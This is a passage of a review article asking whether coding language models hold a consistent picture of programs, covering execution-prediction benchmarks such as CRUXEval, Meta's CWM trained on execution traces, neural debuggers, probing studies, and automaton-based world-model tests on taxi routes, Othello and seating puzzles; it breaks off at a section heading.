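# Do coding models have a consistent picture of programs? The evidence from execution, codebases and agents at work

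## What it means for a coding model to have a consistent picture of a program

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by repeatedly reading and editing files, running commands and acting on the results. To change software reliably, it needs some understanding of what code does when it runs and how the parts of a system depend on one another. Researchers disagree about whether the models have this understanding. They also disagree about how to test for it, because a model can correctly state what a function returns and then contradict that answer when it describes the same function.

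*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agent Codex works. The software around the model, called the harness, sends it a prompt that contains instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model replies either with a message to the user, which ends the turn, or with a tool call, such as a request to run a shell command. The harness carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One turn can include hundreds of such calls. Anthropic's guide to its own agent, *How Claude Code works*, divides the same loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. In both products, the model works with the program only through text that the harness passes to it, and it can ask the harness to run the code.

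### States, rules and traces

A program's state is the values of all its variables, and the point it has reached in the code, at one moment of execution. The semantics of a programming language are the rules that determine what each construct does to that state. An execution trace is the ordered record of the statements a program ran and the state after each. *The Path Not Taken* (Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues, 2026) represents a trace as a sequence of pairs $\langle s_t, \sigma_t \rangle$, where $s_t$ is the statement executed at step $t$ and $\sigma_t$ is the corresponding state.

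A world model is an internal representation that lets a system predict the next state from the present state and an action. Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging Code World Models*, applies the idea to code by treating each executed statement as the action. A world model of Python is then an approximation to a transition function $T$, with

$$\sigma_t = T(\sigma_{t-1}, s_t),$$

and simulating a program means applying $T$ again and again. A model with a good $T$ could work through code unlike anything in its training data. A model without one has to reach its answers some other way.

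Three lines of Python are enough to show what is at stake:

```python
a = [1]
b = a
b.append(2)
```

Python variables are names that refer to objects, as the Python documentation explains. The second line gives the existing list a second name, which programmers call aliasing. The third line changes that list in place, so the change shows under both names. If the third line were `b = b + [2]`, Python would build a new list for `b` and leave `a` alone, while `b += [2]` would change the shared list. Batchelder, in *Facts and myths about Python names and values*, describes this as the difference between rebinding a name and mutating a value.

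Now put four questions to a model. The table gives the correct answers beside two invented sets of replies.

| Question | Python | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the final value of `b`? | `[1, 2]` | `[1, 2]` | `[1, 2]` |
| What is the final length of `a`? | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Are `a` and `b` the same object? | yes | no | yes |
| Would `b = a.copy()` in the second line change the final contents of either list? | yes, `a` would stay `[1]` | no | yes |

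The answers in Set B cannot all be true of the same run. If `a` and `b` are the same list and that list has two elements, then the length of `a` is two. A reader can see this without running the code, because an object has only one length. At least one of the answers must be wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which.

Set A passes every check of that kind because its answers would all be correct in a language where assignment copies the list. In Python, assignment doesn't copy the list, so Set A gets only one of the four answers right. Set B gets three right, so a researcher who counted correct answers would prefer the model that gave Set B, even though its answers contradict each other.

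The example also shows that a picture of a program must record which names share an object, as well as their values. Hasanov and colleagues define the state as a mapping from variables to their values. Read literally, that mapping is the same after `b = a` as after `b = a.copy()`, because both names have the value `[1]`. But the next line leads to different results in the two cases, so the mapping alone cannot determine the next state. Even after `copy()`, the two lists can share the objects inside them. The Python documentation's *copy* page explains that a shallow copy builds a new container and fills it with references to the original contents, so if `a` is `[[1]]`, a shallow copy of `a` is a separate outer list around the same inner one.

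### Four properties that studies often merge

Accuracy means that a model's answers match what the interpreter does. Internal consistency means that a model's answers or actions about one program or system agree with each other, whether or not they are correct. Robustness means that an answer stays the same after a meaning-preserving change, which is a rewrite that leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, such as renaming `a` to `prices`. Use means that a model's actions follow from its answers. For example, a model fails at use if it correctly answers that `b = a` makes both names refer to one list but then, when told to leave the original list unchanged, writes `b = a` and appends to `b`, which changes the original.

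Researchers can score internal consistency without knowing the correct answers. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), models judged whether code met a requirement and explained their verdicts. A separate model, GPT-4o, then compared each verdict with its explanation and was told to ignore whether the code was correct. A "no" followed by an argument that the code complies counts as a contradiction, and so does the reverse. Because the grader is also a language model, its labels contain some errors.

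In practice, a model can easily be consistent and still wrong. *INSIDE the Student's Mind* (2026) had models play a programming student by writing out the student's reasoning and then the student's edit to the code. When models were only prompted, between 86.9% and 99.0% of the claims in the reasoning showed up in the edit. The paper's own system, INSIDE, scored about the same or lower, at 83.0% to 87.3%, but matched real students' edits better. The models were imitating a student rather than an interpreter, but the result probably carries over, because a model that writes both the reasoning and the code can easily make them agree.

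The opposite case, accurate on average and unreliable about any given program, shows up in the way scores are added together. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, tested models on ten varied inputs for each program. Besides average accuracy they reported the share of programs on which a model got every input right:

$$\text{PSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} c_{k,1}\, c_{k,2} \cdots c_{k,10}$$

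Here $N$ is the number of programs, and $c_{k,i}$ is 1 if the model correctly predicts the output of program $k$ on input $i$ and 0 otherwise. The product is 1 only if all ten predictions for a program are right. A model with 90% average accuracy could have a program-level strict robustness (PSR) of 90%, if it gets every input right on nine programs in ten and every input wrong on the rest, or a PSR of zero, if it misses one input on every program. Spiess and colleagues call PSR a measure of robustness, but predicting the output for a new input is a new question, not a restatement of the old one, so in the terms used here PSR is closer to accuracy counted program by program. Their separate tests with renamed variables and rearranged code do measure robustness.

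A model can also become much better at predicting execution without becoming visibly better at using that ability to repair software. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Meta's researchers trained a model of 8 billion parameters with and without Python execution traces. The traces raised its accuracy at predicting what short functions return from 44.6% to 73.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects that an agent has to fix, the model scored 18.6% without the traces and 18.4% with them. However, a further round of training came between the two measurements, and a small model that fixes fewer than a fifth of the issues may be failing for many other reasons.

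### From one function to a running system

The state of a software system includes its files, configuration, database contents and running services. In *CWM* (short for Code World Model, 2025), Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team trained one model on records of both individual functions and whole codebases. In the function records, the action is a line of Python and the observation is the local variables after it runs. In the codebase records, the action is a shell command or a file edit, and the observation is whatever the machine returns. The team collected 3 million of the codebase records from agents working on bugs in real codebases.

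Programs that share a file can have a problem similar to aliasing. Say a web application and a nightly billing job read the same settings file. If an agent shortens a timeout in that file to fix the web application, it also shortens the timeout for the billing job, just as appending through `b` changed `a`. But if the billing job is already running and loaded its settings before the edit, it keeps the old timeout until it restarts. Until then, the agent can correctly report that both programs read the file and that the billing job's timeout is unaffected, even though the two statements seem contradictory. Contradictions are therefore harder to establish in a system than in three lines of Python, because they can depend on what each program loaded and when.

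A dependency graph, which maps the parts of a codebase that rely on each other, would show that the two programs share a file but not whether the billing job is running. The source text is enough to answer every question about the short Python program, but a live system also has facts that appear in no source file, and an agent has to look them up, remember them or guess.

Information the agent has already looked up can also become outdated or be lost from its context. When the context fills up, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the session may be lost. How much harm a wrong picture does depends on which part of the state it concerns. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it, so a user can undo the edit, but it has no snapshots for changes to databases, outside services or deployments.

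### Output prediction and the CRUXEval benchmark

Most of the evidence about models and execution comes from output prediction, in which a model states what a program returns on a given input without running it. The standard benchmark, *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024), consists of 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with one input and its output. In one task, the model sees the function and the input and predicts the output. In the other, it sees the function and the output and must find an input that produces that output. Any input that works counts as correct.

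Gu and colleagues generated about 102,000 functions by prompting Code Llama 34B with the names of 69 standard operations on strings, dictionaries and lists. They kept functions of 75 to 300 characters that finish within two seconds, and removed those with floating-point arithmetic, imports, randomness, side effects or uncaught errors. They wanted problems that a good programmer could solve in about a minute without writing anything down.

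CRUXEval's scoring can miss a contradiction between a model's answers. In one example, a function strips every trailing "a" from a string and then every trailing "e". Given the input "xxxxaaee", GPT-4 predicted the output "xxxx". The correct output is "xxxxaa", because the string still ends in "e" when the code looks for a trailing "a". Asked for an input that yields "xxxxaa", GPT-4 correctly offered "xxxxaae". The two inputs differ only by one trailing "e", which the function removes, so they must give the same output. GPT-4's answers imply that they give different outputs, but CRUXEval scores the answers separately, as one wrong and one right.

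In 2024, GPT-4 had the best result, scoring 81% on outputs and 75% on inputs when it reasoned in writing first. CWM reached 94.3% on outputs in September 2025. Spiess and colleagues measured 99% for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on the 684 functions for which they could also generate ten other inputs.

Even scores that high are weak evidence that a model has a consistent picture. If the aliasing example were in a function that returns `b`, a model that wrongly treats assignment as copying the list would still predict the correct output, `[1, 2]`. Asking for the value of `a` as well would expose the mistake.

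Each function also has only one input, so the test covers only one path through its branches. Hasanov and colleagues argue that this gives a narrow view, and that a fixed public set of inputs and outputs can end up in training data. Their own benchmark pairs two tasks on 445 programs. The model first predicts which lines run on a given input, then changes the input so that a skipped branch runs. They tested 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 Mini, and found that models that did well on one task did not reliably succeed at both. Altering the inputs alone can also expose a weakness. In tests by Spiess and colleagues, GPT-5.2 scored about 20 points lower on altered inputs, though Gemini 3 Pro's score did not drop.

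CRUXEval is also limited by its filters, which admit only short functions that touch no files and import nothing, so even a perfect score would leave larger programs and whole systems untested. Most other benchmarks of code reasoning also stay at the level of single functions, according to *CodeSense* (2025). *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (October 2026) tested models on 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, with no tools allowed. The strongest setting, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort, predicted 93.0% of final outputs on inputs that led to shorter runs and 77.0% on inputs that led to longer ones. Its accuracy was 65.5% when it had to give the values of chosen variables partway through a loop, and 63.5% when it had to give them just after the loop. These last two tasks also used modified source code and required a structured answer,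 so losing track of state may not explain the whole drop, but they do expose errors that the score for final outputs on shorter runs misses.

### Three views

One view is that training on enough code, or on traces of code running, teaches a model program semantics, giving it something that works like a transition function. A more sceptical view is that models rely on partial shortcuts, patterns that give right answers on familiar code and fail elsewhere. Maharaj, Saxena and Tamilselvam (2026) put this strongly in *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon*, writing that models which generate text one token at a time treat code purely as text. A third view is that much of this matters less for an agent, which can run the code and read the result. The disagreement can be tested by giving a model unfamiliar programming-language rules. A model that has learned to apply semantics should follow rules supplied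 in its prompt, whereas one that relies on shortcuts should fall back on what it knows from training (its parametric memory). *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) reports heavy reliance on this memory among open-source coding models. The views also differ on whether a model's answers about one program agree with each other, and on whether its simulation stays accurate over thousands of steps, where an agent could simply run the program instead. Running code helps less when a codebase is too large to read in full, or when no command will reveal the fact an agent needs. A further question is whether agents fail in real work because they have a wrong picture of the program.

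## The case that models learn what programs do

A language model learns code by predicting the next token, a short unit of text, without being told what the code does. One reason to think it learns this anyway is that knowing what code does makes prediction much easier. Suppose a file defines a function `total` and then tests it with a line that begins `assert total([2, 3]) ==`. The next token is almost certainly `5` if the function adds up its list and `6` if it multiplies. Remembering similar files helps with common functions, but there are far too many functions and inputs for a model to store every answer. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, make this argument and add that later training encourages the same learning, because developers train models on execution traces and reward them when their code compiles and passes tests.

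This is a reason to expect models to learn semantics, but it doesn't show that they do. Training rewards a correct prediction however the model reaches it, so a shortcut that is right nearly as often as a method based on semantics earns nearly the same reward. To find out whether models learn semantics, researchers have looked inside them, and have also measured what changes when a model trains on records of programs running.

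### Recovering program states from a small Transformer

The evidence from inside models starts with an experiment first published in 2023. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) trained a small Transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, from scratch with 350 million parameters. Its training programs were in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. They had no loops or branches and used five operations: `move`, `turnLeft`, `turnRight`, `putMarker` and `pickMarker`.

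Each of the 500,000 training examples contained five pairs of starting and final grids, followed by a program of 6 to 10 operations that turns each starting grid into its final grid. The examples never included the intermediate grids. Jin and Rinard then tested the trained model on 10,000 new sets of grids, and it wrote a correct program for 92.4% of them.

Jin and Rinard then trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text). After each operation the model wrote, they ran the partial program to find out where the robot was. The probes had to predict the robot's position relative to its start, the direction it faced, and whether an obstacle stood in front of it. The geometric mean of the three accuracies was 63.2% for a linear probe and 82.3% for a small two-layer network.

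In the first half of training, the model wrote repetitive programs and got about 10% right. At one point it answered every request with nine `pickMarker` operations. Between 50% and 75% of the way through, its programs became much more varied, but only 25% were right by the end of that period. In the last quarter, the variety stayed about the same while the share of correct programs rose above 90%. Probe accuracy was lowest in the middle period and then rose with the share of correct programs. Over the second half of training, a straight-line fit between the linear probe's accuracy and the share of correct programs had an $R^2$ of 0.904. Any two quantities that rise over the same period will correlate, so the timing is suggestive but not conclusive.

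Jin and Rinard also trained probes to predict where the robot would be one or two operations later, before the model had written those operations. The evidence here is weaker. Assuming that the robot's state won't change gives 83.9% accuracy one step ahead, compared with 79.2% for the best probe. Two steps ahead, the best probe is slightly more accurate, at 77.3% compared with 75.6%. However, the comparison slightly favors the baseline, because it starts from the robot's true current state, while the probes have to recover that state.

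### How much of this did the probe learn?

A probe could succeed even if the model doesn't track the positions. The activations may contain only the starting grids and a list of the operations so far, and the probe, which is trained on the true positions, may have learned to execute the list. Jin and Rinard call this the syntactic record hypothesis.

To test whether the activations held only a list of operations, Jin and Rinard changed what the operations mean and left everything else alone. Under the "flip" rules, `turnLeft` and `turnRight` swap meanings. Under the "adversarial" rules, every operation has a new effect. For example, `turnRight` moves the robot forward. Jin and Rinard re-ran the same programs under the new rules and trained new probes to predict the new states from the original activations. If the activations held only a list of operations, a probe should learn the new rules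 about as easily as the real ones.

| Probe | Real rules | Flip rules | Adversarial rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The new probes did worse in every case, and Jin and Rinard reject the hypothesis on that basis. The flip rules are probably the fairer comparison, because they mirror the real rules and are just as complex. Under the adversarial rules, all five operations can change the robot's position or direction, whereas `putMarker` and `pickMarker` never do under the real rules. The adversarial states may therefore be harder to track whatever the model represents. Under the flip rules, the drop is 5.9 points for the linear probe but only 1.7 for the two-layer network, which suggests that a stronger probe can do much of the interpreting itself. Part of the gap could also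 arise because the prompt contains the final grids, which fit the real rules and not the altered ones.

So the experiment is good evidence that training on text alone can align a model's activations with what its programs do, but weaker evidence about how much of the 82.3% is due to the model.

### Training on executions: the Code World Model

Meta's researchers included intermediate program states in the training data for *CWM*, a 32-billion-parameter model from September 2025, whereas Jin and Rinard had left them out of theirs. They first trained *CWM* on 8 trillion tokens of general text, about 30% of it code. They then trained it on another 5 trillion tokens, 30% of which came from records of programs running and agents working. After that, they fine-tuned it on worked examples and used reinforcement learning on programming, mathematics and software engineering tasks.

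To make the traces, the team collected Python functions from online sources and generated inputs for them, partly with another language model. They ran each function and recorded its local variables at every line, which produced over 120 million traced functions. They also traced correct and incorrect solutions to programming-contest problems, and the unit tests of more than 21,000 snapshots of real codebases.

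A trace alternates between the local variables and the line that runs next, and it abbreviates any value that hasn't changed since the previous step. Suppose the three-line aliasing example sits inside a function that ends by returning `a`. Its trace would look roughly like this:

| Local variables before the line | Line that runs |
|---|---|
| none | `a = [1]` |
| `a` is `[1]` | `b = a` |
| `a` unchanged, `b` is `[1]` | `b.append(2)` |
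| `a` is `[1, 2]`, `b` is `[1, 2]` | `return a` |

The values in the third row don't show that `a` and `b` are the same list. But the model also has the source code and the earlier steps in its context, and it has to take `b = a` into account to get the fourth row right. The model can therefore learn about aliasing from a trace that doesn't record it, as long as a later line exposes it. It can't learn about global variables or effects outside the program, such as changes to files, in this way, because the function traces leave them out.

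The 3 million agent records, which come from about 3,150 codebases, provide some of what is missing. In 55% of the records, an agent tries to fix a real issue. In the rest, it tries to fix a bug that the team planted, for example by swapping two variables or deleting a return statement. The team kept the failed attempts because they wanted to teach the model how a machine responds to commands. They trained it to predict those responses as well as the agent's actions.

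CWM's accuracy at predicting CRUXEval outputs depends heavily on how it reaches the answer. Reasoning in ordinary language gives the 94.3% mentioned earlier. Writing out the full trace gives 87.7% but uses fewer tokens, an average of 497 compared with 1,164. When the model must use the trace format to predict the return value directly, without the intermediate states, it scores 58.1%. In the full traces, 96.9% of the predicted states match the interpreter's exactly.

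Models do much better when they write out the trace than when they jump to the answer. We would expect this gap if a model had learned a transition function, since it could apply one line at a time far better than many at once. But the gap alone doesn't prove that the model has learned one, because writing out steps gives any model more computation. The simulation is also not reliable everywhere, and Rahmani counts both wrong answers and traces that hit the token limit.

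Meta's team also tested whether models can tell if a program ever stops, which goes beyond what any trace can show. The test used 230 small Python programs, half of which run forever on some input. With reasoning, CWM scored about 94%. So did Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size from Alibaba, so a model evidently doesn't need CWM's training recipe to acquire whatever ability this test measures. Without reasoning, CWM scored 37%, below the 50% it would get by always answering that the program stops.

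### What trace training improves

Meta's comparison of models with 8 billion parameters, mentioned earlier, covered other training data as well as traces. All scores are percentages.

| Extra training data | CRUXEval outputs | CRUXEval inputs | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 44.1 | 14.6 |
| Pull requests | 44.6 | 45.8 | 18.6 |
| Pull requests and traces | 73.9 | 51.5 | 18.4 |
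| Pull requests, traces and agent records | 74.5 | 54.8 | 22.1 |

Unlike the traces, the agent records helped the model fix real issues, raising its score by 3.7 points. That gain may come from practice rather than a better model of the environment, because the records show agents doing the kind of work that SWE-bench tests. The full CWM fixes 53.9% of the issues in a single attempt. The ablations don't measure how much the traces contribute to that result, because the team ran them only on the smaller models and without reinforcement learning.

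Trace training also works on general-purpose models. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite traces as plain-English explanations, then fine-tuned two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the explanations. Accuracy at predicting outputs on CRUXEval rose from 37.5% to 68.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 48.5% to 75.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

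They then tested the skill on contest problems. A version of CWM wrote a solution, predicted what it would print on the example tests, and revised it if the prediction looked wrong. It solved 63.2% of the problems in one test set. A version trained only to solve such problems solved 60.8%, and replacing the predictions with real test runs gave 65.3%. Simulation therefore gave about half the gain of running the code. The same procedure lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 10.6 points when Maimon and colleagues applied it without the extra training. All of these problems fit in a single file, and the experiments don't cover work on whole codebases.

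*Do Code Semantics Help?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports smaller gains. The researchers fine-tuned three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to repair buggy code, with and without execution traces, and compared five trace formats. The most consistently helpful format improved repair by 0.3 to 1.4 points. On CRUXEval output prediction, the best format for each model added 0.7 to 4.0 points, compared with 27 or more in the experiments by Maimon and colleagues.

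Two differences could explain this. Wang and colleagues define the trace as part of the input, along with the buggy code, and the fix as the output to predict, whereas CWM had to predict the traces themselves. The amounts of data also differ. Wang and colleagues used at most 33 million tokens of repair examples, while CWM was trained on about 80 million separate explanations. If the first difference explains the results, models learn execution by predicting it and learn much less from seeing it written out. Neither group tested that directly.

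### Neural debuggers

A model that writes out every step of a program's run may need only a good grasp of single lines, but skipping steps is harder. Beck, Gehring and colleagues trained models to skip steps in *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (March 2026). A debugger lets a programmer pause a running program, inspect its variables and choose where to pause next. The models predict what a debugger would show after an action such as stepping into a function call, stepping over it, running to the end of the current function or running to a chosen line. The last two actions can skip many states that the model never writes down.

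The researchers fine-tuned CWM on 50 billion tokens of this data. The fine-tuned model predicted 83.2% of CRUXEval outputs in a single step when the prompt specified the line to stop at. Without that information it scored 77.9%, almost 20 points above CWM's original single-step score. A model with only 1.8 billion parameters, trained from scratch on debugger data, scored 57.7% when given the line. So models can do some of the work of simulating a program internally, without writing out the steps.

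However, predictions became less accurate as jumps skipped more states, and the small models lost accuracy faster. Most mistakes were in the values of variables, while the models were more reliable about which line would run next.

Beck and colleagues also trained their models to run programs backwards, from a state to one that could have come before it. Many earlier states are usually possible. A sorted list, for example, could have started in any order. On CRUXEval, the larger model found an input that produced the required output 66.5% of the time. An ordinary interpreter can't run programs backwards, so a learned model of execution could offer something here that running the code does not. The researchers scored the two directions separately, so their results don't show whether a model's forward and backward predictions agree. They propose neural debuggers as a component for coding agents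 but haven't yet tested them in one.

### Probing general models

CWM and the neural debuggers show that a model can learn to simulate execution when researchers train it to. Two studies from 2026 probed general models to see whether they learn semantics without this training.

*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, October 2026) looked at variable roles, which are recurring patterns in how programs use a variable. A "stepper" moves through a predictable sequence, as a loop counter does. A "gatherer" accumulates values, and a "most-wanted holder" keeps the best value found so far. The classification has eleven roles and predates language models. Roles are a reasonable test of semantics because they depend on how a value changes as the program runs, and the same role can appear under many variable names and in many forms.

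The researchers automatically labelled variables by role in 126,926 real source files and probed five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. The probes identified the roles with an average precision of 0.90, where a probe with no information would score 0.50. Replacing a variable's name with a neutral one barely changed the results. The researchers then edited the code so that a variable lost its role. For instance, deleting the comparison that decides when to update `best` would leave it holding the latest value instead of the best one. The probes scored the original higher than the edited version in 81% to 88% of pairs, but they still classed 68% to 71% of the edited variables as having the role. The probes presumably rely partly on how code with that role tends to look, since a simple classifier given only the code's text ranked 75% of the pairs correctly.

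In July, Silva and colleagues recorded the activations of two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, as the models worked as coding agents on 1,231 software tasks. At each point, a linear probe predicted from the activations whether the current code would pass the benchmark's tests. They measured the probe by AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen passing case above a randomly chosen failing one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best probes reached 0.83 for Qwen and 0.73 for Laguna.

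They also report a "programming horizon", meaning that the probes could predict better than chance whether the code would pass about 25 steps later, before the agent had made the intervening edits. For Laguna, the AUC at that distance was about 0.55 on one benchmark and 0.65 on the other. But the agents made a median of two edits in 52 steps, so the code was often the same 25 steps later. A probe that detects whether a task is easy would also beat chance at any distance, and some predictive power did remain 50 steps ahead. The results for the current code are stronger, although the activations may partly reflect test output the agent had just read.

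### Does the model use what a probe can read?

A probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but the model may never use it. Silva and colleagues acknowledge this about their own results. Researchers can find out whether the model uses the information by changing the activations and observing whether the output changes to match.

Vasson and colleagues tried this with variable roles. They identified directions in the activations associated with each role, then strengthened or removed them while Gemma models wrote solutions to short Python exercises. Strengthening a direction rarely produced the role. Removing one often eliminated the role, in 41 of 91 cases for the smallest model and 131 of 187 for the largest. But the program passed its tests in only 2 of those 41 cases and 15 of those 131. Changes that left working code were not clearly more common than with random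 directions. The interventions seem to have mostly damaged the models' ability to write code. They could have failed because the models don't use role information or because the researchers had found the wrong directions.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that models use the information in their activations in *From Brewing into Resolution*. They gave 16 models short Python programs, each with a single-digit answer, and ran two tests on the activations at each layer. The first used an ordinary probe for the correct digit. The second copied the activations into another run of the same model, whose prompt contained the question but not the code, and let the remaining layers finish. If that run produced the correct digit, the model's later layers could use the information in the copied activations.

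The two tests often gave different results. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the model studied most closely, a probe could read the answer about 11 layers (38% of the model's depth) before the rest of the network could use it. Sometimes the answer never became usable. As programs went from one level of function calls to three, the share in which the model reached a usable answer and kept it fell from 61.1% to 2.5%, even though probes could still find the answer at about the same depth. The objection is therefore correct in many cases.

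But the unused information could still correct some of the model's wrong answers. In some cases, the model had reached a usable correct answer, but later layers changed it. Copying the earlier activations into a later layer corrected 47.8% of these answers. In other cases, a probe could read the correct answer, but the model never got it into a usable form. Moving those activations closer to the output corrected between 22% and 38% of these answers, depending on the type of program.

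Chen and colleagues also compared programs containing a loop with equivalent programs that write out every repetition. For 70 of the written-out programs that the model had got wrong, they transplanted part of the model's computation from the matching loop version. This corrected 13 answers. Transplants from a random program corrected none, so the effect depended on what was transplanted and not just on disturbing the model's computation.

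All of these interventions relied on the researchers knowing the correct answer in advance. They show that a model's later layers can use information about a program's result, but they don't show that models normally get their answers that way. The models also had to produce the digit immediately, whereas a coding agent can reason at length before it answers.

The models in these experiments also differ greatly from the agents that most programmers use. Jin and Rinard's Transformer was trained on only one toy language with no loops. CWM and the neural debuggers were trained on the same skill that the tests measured. The general models were open-weight and had at most 35 billion parameters. Silva and colleagues expect similar results from frontier models but haven't demonstrated them. Outside researchers can't read the activations of closed commercial models, so evidence about those models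 has to come from their behavior.

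## The case that models rely on partial shortcuts

High accuracy alone can't show how a system gets its answers, because two systems can give the same answers in different ways. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) describe a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards by looking up the moves so far in a table. The program is never wrong, but they think it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game.

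On the shortcut view, a coding model could learn thousands of partial rules, each of which works on some kinds of code, without any representation that ties them together. It wouldn't need to memorize answers. One rule might be that a function called `total` returns a sum, and another that a loop over `range(n)` runs `n` times. On familiar code, several rules usually apply at once and lead to the same answer, so the model scores highly. The lack of a unifying representation shows only when a task is unfamiliar and the rules conflict or don't apply, so adding more familiar questions to a benchmark won't expose it.

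### Two histories, one state

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed two tests to expose the gap. They assume the world is a deterministic finite automaton, which has a finite set of states and actions and a rule that, for each state and action, either gives the next state or rejects the action as invalid.

For example, a box starts empty and holds at most three items. The actions are `add` and `remove`, and the state is the number of items. The only invalid actions are `remove` when the box is empty and `add` when it is full.

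The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s, makes it possible to define a state without looking inside the box. Two histories $s_1$ and $s_2$ are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are valid after both:

$$s_1 \equiv s_2 \iff \text{for every continuation } x,\ s_1x \text{ is valid exactly when } s_2x \text{ is valid.}$$

Two histories are equivalent if the same sequences of actions can follow both, and the smallest automaton that describes the world has one state for each group of equivalent histories. For example, `add` and `add, add, remove` are equivalent because both leave one item in the box. But `add, add` leaves two items, so `remove, remove` can follow it but can't follow `add`. A single further action doesn't separate `add` from `add, add`, because a box with one item and a box with two both allow `add` and `remove`.

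Now consider a shortcut that starts with `add` and then always proposes the opposite of the last action. It never proposes an invalid action, whatever the history. A box that has just gained an item isn't empty, and a box that has just lost one isn't full. The shortcut therefore scores 100% on any test that checks its next action, even though it doesn't count the items. It fails both of the tests that follow from the theorem:

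| Histories | Items | Correct behavior | The shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| `add` and `add, add, remove` | 1 and 1 | allow the same continuations | allows `remove` after `add` but not after `add, add, remove` |
| `add, add` and `add` | 2 and 1 | allow `remove, remove` only after `add, add` | allows it after neither |

Vafa and colleagues call these tests compression and distinction. Both use the boundary between two histories, which is the set of shortest continuations that are valid after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$. Let $B$ be the true boundary and $\hat{B}$ the one implied by the model. Let $D$ be the set of all continuations that are truly valid after $s_1$ but not $s_2$, and $\hat{D}$ the set that the model allows after $s_1$ but not $s_2$. Then

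$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap \hat{D}|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|\hat{B} \cap D|}{|\hat{B}|}.$$

The distinction test uses histories that lead to different states and measures both precision and recall. For `add, add` and `add`, every continuation in the true boundary ends in two removals, which the shortcut never allows, so its recall is zero. The compression test uses histories that lead to the same state. The true boundary is then empty, so the model's precision is 1 if it allows the same continuations after both histories and 0 if it doesn't.

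A language model gives every token some probability, so the researchers counted a continuation as allowed if each of its tokens had a probability above 0.01. They proved that a model recovers the automaton if it allows exactly the valid next tokens after every history. A model that is only nearly right may not have recovered it. In one of their examples, players drop disks into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until the grid is full. A model that picks columns at random, with no information about the grid, makes a valid move in more than 99% of states.

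### Taxi routes, Othello and seating puzzles

The researchers then applied the tests to a real street map by training Transformers on taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each ride was a line of text listing the origin and destination, followed by the turns. One model was trained on shortest routes, one on shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and one on random walks. On new trips, all three produced valid routes at least 96% of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route in 97% of cases.

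The researchers then added detours by sometimes replacing the model's turn with a random legal one. A route to the destination always remained.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with detours at 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest, altered distances | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% |
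| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% |

Detours at just 1% of turns reduced the share of valid routes from 99% to 69% for the model trained on shortest routes. The model trained on random walks still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half of its turns were replaced. But the map that researchers reconstructed from its routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan, so occasional errors don't explain the result.

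The random-walk model's compression score of 0.50 probably makes it look worse than it is. The researchers sampled 30 continuations for each pair of histories and failed the pair if they found a single disagreement. If disagreements were independent, a disagreement rate of about 2.3% per continuation would fail half the pairs. The scores of 0.05 and 0.10 are harder to explain this way, and the models with those scores also failed in use.

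The results for Othello showed a similar contrast. A model trained on tournament games had a compression score of 0.00, and a model trained on synthetic games scored 0.98. With random detours at 10% of moves, the tournament model completed 5% of its games legally and the synthetic model 97%. This shows that a Transformer can pass the tests, but whether it does can depend on its training data. Skilled play covers a narrow range of positions, so a model trained on it can do well without learning the rest.

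The researchers also tested eight general language models on puzzles about seating three people. If two sets of statements leave the same seating arrangements possible, a further statement should be acceptable after both or neither. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. Qwen 1.5 110B had the best compression score, 0.53. These failures occurred even though the models could reason in writing before they answered.

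### Later tests in chess, finance and physics

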